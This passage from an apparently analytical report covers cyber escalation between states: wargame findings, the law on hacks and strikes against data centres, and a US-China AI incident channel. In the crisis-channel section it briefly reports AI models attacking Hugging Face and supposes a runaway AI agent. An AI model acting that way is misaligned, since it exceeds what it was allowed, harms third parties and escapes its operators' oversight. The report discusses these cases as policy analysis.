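Players seem to take the games seriously. In one of Schneider and colleagues' games, a team overruled its head of government for wanting to use nuclear weapons, then impeached that player. Thomas Schelling, an economist who helped run crisis games during the Cold War, recalled that players came to treat the crisis as one that was real or could be. But this immersion lasts an afternoon, while a quarantine of Taiwan might last for weeks, and exhaustion is one reason leaders misjudge each other.

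Surveys are less realistic than wargames because people answer alone, in a few minutes, without consulting colleagues. The choice of method can affect the results, as it did when researchers used both a survey and a wargame to study smaller, more precise nuclear weapons. Survey respondents were more likely to escalate if they had such weapons, but the effect was weaker in the wargame. Results from the firebreak surveys might also change if respondents had to discuss their answers with a defence minister and an intelligence adviser.

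Wargames are difficult to make both repeatable and lifelike. Schneider and colleagues could compare 115 teams because no opponent responded to the teams' moves. But in escalation each side responds to the other, so their game shows only how willing people are to take the next step. The CSIS game had an opponent that responded to every move, but it was played only once. Running an interactive crisis 100 times would be better, but it would take many experienced people. AI opponents could reduce the number needed, if they behaved enough like people.

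Western games also tend to have Westerners playing China. *A Wargame to Take Taiwan, from China's Perspective* (Michaels and Williams, 2025) describes an exercise in August 2025 in which 25 experts spent two days at Syracuse University planning an invasion of Taiwan from Beijing's point of view. This approach should reduce the habit of treating China as an obstacle in an American plan. But the experts were academics, policy analysts, and current and former American officials, who could still only guess what Chinese leaders fear most.

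### Where the games match the historical record

In mild crises, wargame players have acted much as governments have. In the first crisis of the nuclear game, teams relied mostly on diplomacy and sanctions and used their armed forces defensively. About 40% hacked military targets and 30% hacked civilian ones, but none used nuclear weapons. Many players described hacking as the less escalatory option. President Trump similarly chose it over air strikes on Iran in 2019.

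This agreement is weaker confirmation than it appears, because many players are experts who know the history. Someone who has read that cyberattacks rarely lead to war will probably treat them as safe in a game. The research also comes from a small group of people. A Hoover Institution (2020) presentation lists eight works as evidence of a threshold between hacking and more violent action, and five of them have Schneider or Valeriano as an author. The eight works use different methods, so together they are stronger evidence than a single study, but weaker than eight independent ones.

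When countries use force, the games again resemble history, with hacking accompanying force instead of replacing it. In the second crisis, 85% of the teams launched air attacks, and most of those with a cyber weapon used it as well. Russia disabled Viasat's modems before invading Ukraine, and the United States combined hacking with force at the start of its war with Iran.

The games differ most clearly from real events in how readily people use their most dangerous cyber weapons. In the game, more than four-fifths of the teams that could hack a nuclear rival's command system during an invasion did so. No government is publicly known to have tried this in a crisis. Red Kraken attacked the ports on its first move, whereas Volt Typhoon's hackers have kept their access to American infrastructure for years without using it for sabotage.

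Part of the explanation is that real governments have not faced an invasion by a nuclear-armed equal, so the game may accurately predict behavior in a situation that has never happened. But the researchers also told the players that their cyber weapon would probably work. A real president would hear from officials who were less sure and reluctant to give up their access, so the 82% and 92% figures are probably too high as forecasts, even if the temptation behind them is real.

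Nobody has run a controlled experiment on the loss of a large AI data centre. The closest anyone has come is the two tabletop exercises involving AI sabotage that David Abecassis described. Researchers could adapt the nuclear game fairly easily by telling some teams that a hack had cut off their AI for a day, and others that it had destroyed the chips and would set them back two years. If the second group were much more willing to respond by bombing, the restraint that followed earlier cyberattacks would be a poor guide to how countries would react to lasting damage to their AI infrastructure.

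## Laws, agreements and crisis channels

Wargame players can choose almost any response to a hack, but a real president would first hear from lawyers. Their advice would affect which options officials proposed and whether allies would help, though it would not stop a leader determined to fight.

### When a hack counts as an armed attack

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter bans the use of force between states, and Article 51 lets a state defend itself with force after an "armed attack". In a 1986 case between Nicaragua and the United States, the International Court of Justice held that not every use of force is an armed attack, which has to be graver in its "scale and effects". For example, a country that arms rebels abroad may be using force without having launched an armed attack.

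The *Tallinn Manual*, which legal experts wrote at the invitation of NATO's cyber defence centre, treats a hack as a use of force if its effects are comparable to those of a physical attack. Most hacks fall far short of this because they copy data or interrupt a service temporarily, and states have never agreed that financial loss is enough. The experts agreed that Stuxnet was a use of force but not on whether it was an armed attack.

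In 2012 Harold Koh, then the US State Department's legal adviser, gave three examples of cyberattacks that would probably count as a use of force: causing a nuclear meltdown, opening a dam above a populated area, and crashing planes by disabling air traffic control. The United States also rejects the International Court of Justice's distinction between a use of force and an armed attack grave enough to justify self-defence. It holds that any illegal use of force can justify self-defence.

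NATO members have said since 2014 that a cyberattack could trigger Article 5, and since 2021 that several smaller attacks might together amount to an armed attack. They would decide case by case. In a crisis over Taiwan, the location of an attack would matter because the treaty covers North America but not Guam. It would cover a data centre in Indiana but not the Pacific bases that Volt Typhoon seems interested in.

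China accepts that the UN Charter applies to cyberspace. But in a 2021 position paper it urged prudence about applying the law on when and how states may fight, for fear of turning cyberspace into a battlefield. It has not said which hacks it would treat as an armed attack, so American planners have no official threshold to rely on.

Applied to a data centre, the rules give a clear answer only at the extremes:

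| What happens | Use of force? | Armed attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Hackers shut the site for an afternoon | Almost certainly not | No |
| The site is offline for weeks and customers lose billions, but nothing breaks | Governments disagree | Probably not |
| Hackers wreck chips and transformers, but nobody dies | Probably | Yes in the American view, uncertain elsewhere |
| Hospitals lose a system they depend on and patients die | Probably, if the attacker could have foreseen it | Likely if many people die |
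| A missile destroys the site | Yes | Yes |

On the second case, the Dutch government said in 2019 that it could not rule out treating a hack with very serious economic effects as a use of force. The third case matters most for AI because the damage is lasting but nobody dies. An American president could claim a right to respond with missiles, and many allies might disagree.

Even after an armed attack, a state may use only the force it needs to defend itself. If the hackers have finished and no further attack is likely, bombing one of their data centres looks more like punishment, which the UN Charter does not allow. After a lesser breach, the victim may take countermeasures, meaning acts that would otherwise be illegal, such as disabling the attacker's servers. These may not involve force, and a victim that takes them against the wrong country breaks the law itself.

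Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) also has little support in law. Hendrycks and Khoja describe sabotaging a rival's bid for dominance as self-defence, but training a model is not an armed attack. Most lawyers who accept striking first accept it only against an imminent attack.

### When a data centre is a lawful target

Once a war has begun, a separate body of law governs what each side may attack, whichever side started it. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* applies this law to the strikes of March 2026. An attacker may target only military objectives. A building qualifies if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage at the time.

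A site is a lawful target only if the armed forces use it now or plan to use it, for example to store intelligence or run targeting software. A contract between Amazon and the Pentagon would therefore not make every Amazon building a target. Nor would a site become one because it had once trained a model that the military now runs somewhere else. In principle, this rule protects many AI training campuses, though an attacker could argue that the next model was meant for the armed forces.

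Commanders should presume that a building is civilian when in doubt. Iranian state television said the strikes were meant "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting the enemy, but Just Security points out that an attacker has to establish a site's role before it fires. There is no public evidence that any military was using the three sites. American rules generally require cloud contractors to keep government data inside the United States, so these sites were less likely to hold any. The same rules make a data centre in Virginia more likely to be a lawful target than one in Dubai.

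Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) called the Iranian attacks on data centres likely war crimes. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) said proof of military use would make a serious case for treating a site as a target, but found no such proof for the sites Iran attacked. These analyses disagree more about how much benefit of the doubt Iran deserves than about the law.

A site with both civilian and military customers can become a lawful target as a whole, but the attack must still be proportionate. The expected harm to civilians and their property must not be excessive compared with the military advantage. There are two views on what to count:

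| Question | United States and Israel | International Committee of the Red Cross |
|---|---|---|
| Do civilian servers inside the building count as civilian harm? | No, if the attacker cannot hit one part without damaging the rest | Yes, if the attacker can identify them |
| Must the attacker look for a way to spare them? | No | Yes, where feasible |
| Do people and buildings nearby count? | Yes | Yes |

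According to the Red Cross, an attacker that could cut off a data centre's military users by hacking would have to do that instead of bombing the building. The law could therefore favour hacking during a war, even though hacking before the war might help cause it.

Backups also affect the calculation, because destroying one of three sites that hold the same military data brings little advantage and so justifies less civilian harm. Indirect harm counts if the attacker could have foreseen it and it leads to injury, death or physical damage. The failure of a medical service would count, but the loss of access to bank accounts in Dubai would not, unless people went hungry as a result. An attacker can rarely foresee much of this harm, because cloud companies do not publish which customers use which building.

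Russia and Ukraine have both joined the 1977 treaty that bans reprisals against civilian property, so Ukraine could not justify hitting Yandex as President Zelensky's "mirror response" if the company's sites were purely civilian. It would have to show that the sites helped Russia's forces. China has joined the treaty, but the United States has not. American lawyers also take the unusual view that attackers may hit industries that sustain an enemy's war effort, which would make it easier to justify striking a large AI company.

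Governments must take feasible steps to protect their own civilians, for instance by running military work in separate buildings. SMEX, a digital rights group based in Beirut, argues that data centres should not be lawful targets, and that governments, operators and customers should take precautions to prevent them from becoming so. Separation would help, but it would also show an enemy which buildings to hit, and armed forces use commercial clouds because they want the companies' best chips.

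### The United Nations norm

In 2015, experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on voluntary norms for peacetime. One is that a state should not knowingly damage another's critical infrastructure, or disrupt the services it provides to the public, where doing so would breach international law. The General Assembly called on all members to follow the norms on 23 December 2015, the same day that hackers caused the first of Ukraine's two blackouts.

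All UN members endorsed the norms again in 2021, but the wording is open to interpretation. Each country decides which of its infrastructure is critical, so Britain could bring its data centres under the norm by adding them to its list. Pre-positioning does not damage or interrupt a system, so Volt Typhoon's hackers could have spent five years inside American networks without clearly breaking the norm. The same would apply to the American hackers whom China accuses of entering its national time service.

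No international body investigates breaches, so a victim has to work out who was responsible and persuade others, which takes time. Since 2024 the UN has kept a directory of officials whom governments can contact about an incident, which may help a victim ask questions before it accuses anyone. Closing the gap for pre-positioning would be harder, because the United States and China apparently both want access to each other's systems in case of war.

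### What happened after the 2015 understanding

In September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets by hacking, or knowingly support such theft, to give its companies a commercial advantage. The agreement is the best test of whether the United States and China can limit their hacking, because security companies were already counting Chinese break-ins and could see whether the number fell.

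In 2016 the American company FireEye reported that break-ins by groups based in China had fallen by about 90% in two years. The decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the 2015 agreement between the United States and China. The United States had just charged five Chinese military officers with hacking, and Xi Jinping was reorganising the armed forces and fighting corruption. The agreement may have prolonged a decline that had other causes. Some of the remaining hackers may also have become harder to detect.

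The improvement did not last. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior National Security Agency official, said China was well outside the agreement's terms. A month later the United States charged two men with stealing secrets from companies in many countries, and linked them to China's Ministry of State Security. China denied the allegations. By then the two countries were in a trade war, so China had less to gain from keeping the agreement.

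The agreement covered only theft for commercial purposes, which suited the United States because it wanted to keep spying for national security. Chinese hackers who stole an American model's weights would break the agreement if they gave them to a company, but arguably not if they gave them to a military laboratory. A breach is therefore difficult to prove, because an investigator who discovers the theft may never learn who received the weights.

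### The AI dialogue and incident channel

On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the proposal left out controls on chip exports. Four days later, China's commerce ministry said the two sides had already held a first AI dialogue during their trade talks, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026).

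At the end of Xi's state visit that week, China and the US announced a regular dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The memorandum could matter more than the AI channel if a data centre failed during a quarantine of Taiwan, since an unexplained outage might not count as an AI incident.

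*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both the American and Chinese announcements. The White House used the term "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, and said the next exchange would take place "by November 2026", while China said "in November".

It is unclear whether that exchange took place. On 10 November, Bessent said the two countries had begun work on a new round of talks and were still setting up the channel, according to the Russian news agency Sputnik (2026). The same day, Secretary of State Marco Rubio described technical-level conversations and said there was nothing to announce (IANS, *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio*, 2026). When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for more coordination on AI risks. Xiong's Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*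 (2026), mentions neither a completed dialogue nor a working channel.

By 5 December neither government appeared to have announced that the November dialogue had taken place or that the channel was open. The technical talks may have been the promised exchange under another name. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the two presidents expect to meet again in Miami in December. The governments may be waiting until then to make an announcement.

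Much of the design is missing too. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that neither side has said who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. In October 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, listed what the talks needed to settle, including which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and what to do about a government that kept quiet.

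Governments can use a crisis channel to warn each other only about incidents they know of. OpenAI took nearly three months to tell Australia about the Medicare intrusion, and it learned of its models' attack on Hugging Face only after the victim had made it public. Unless companies have to report such incidents quickly to their own governments, a Chinese victim might find the intruder well before Washington could send a warning.

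If an American official told Beijing about a runaway AI agent before Chinese investigators found it, Beijing would be more likely to believe that it was an accident than if the explanation came afterwards. But a government could send a false alert to disguise a deliberate attack as an accident, and the other side could check only by seeing the AI company's records. Both governments have reasons to keep the reporting rules vague, since an honest report might reveal what their models can do or where their security is weak.

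Hotlines have a mixed record. The United States and Russia set one up for cyber incidents in 2013, and Obama used it in October 2016 to warn Moscow against interfering in the American election. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before a crisis. Regular test messages would be an easy way to start.

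### Placing some targets off limits

A more ambitious approach would be for states to agree never to attack certain systems. India and Pakistan signed an agreement in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and they have exchanged lists of these sites every January since 1992. The agreement is easy to monitor because the sites are few, they cannot move, and a bombing would be obvious.

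Three versions of this idea could apply to AI and nuclear systems:

| Proposal | How a breach might come to light | Why a state might refuse |
|---|---|---|
| No physical attacks on listed civilian data centres | Satellite pictures and news reports | The list would be a map of valuable targets, and armed forces would have to stay out of the buildings |
| No sabotage of AI data centres in peacetime | Forensic work that could take months | It might want to stop a rival's project that it considered dangerous |
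| No hacking of nuclear command systems | The owner would have to find the intruder in its most secret networks | It might hope to block a nuclear launch |

The second promise would produce many false alarms, because data centres often fail without being attacked. Suppose a country's sites have 200 serious faults a year and a rival causes one more through sabotage. Investigators have a quick test that detects sabotage 90% of the time but wrongly flags 2% of ordinary faults. They would expect about four false alarms and 0.9 correct ones a year. Only about 18% of the warnings would be correct, and a government in a crisis might act on the first one it received.

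A ban would also remove the threat that MAIM depends on. A compromise might protect ordinary commercial sites but not projects that cross an agreed line, though each side would then need to know what the other was doing inside its facilities.

Acton's proposal to ban hacking of nuclear command systems addresses the worst danger, but violations would be almost impossible to prove in public. A government that found an intruder in its systems would not want to reveal how it did so, or admit that its nuclear forces had been vulnerable. Judging by Schneider and colleagues' wargame, governments would also be most tempted to cheat in an acute crisis.

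The ban could be useful even without reliable verification. It would give officials a reason to reject a risky operation in peacetime, and a government that discovered an intruder would know that the other side had accepted that such intrusions were dangerous. Acton concedes that the systems the ban would protect are hard to define. Governments could reduce that problem without any agreement by keeping nuclear command and early-warning work out of commercial data centres. A rival attacking a company's AI would then be less likely to hit nuclear systems by mistake.
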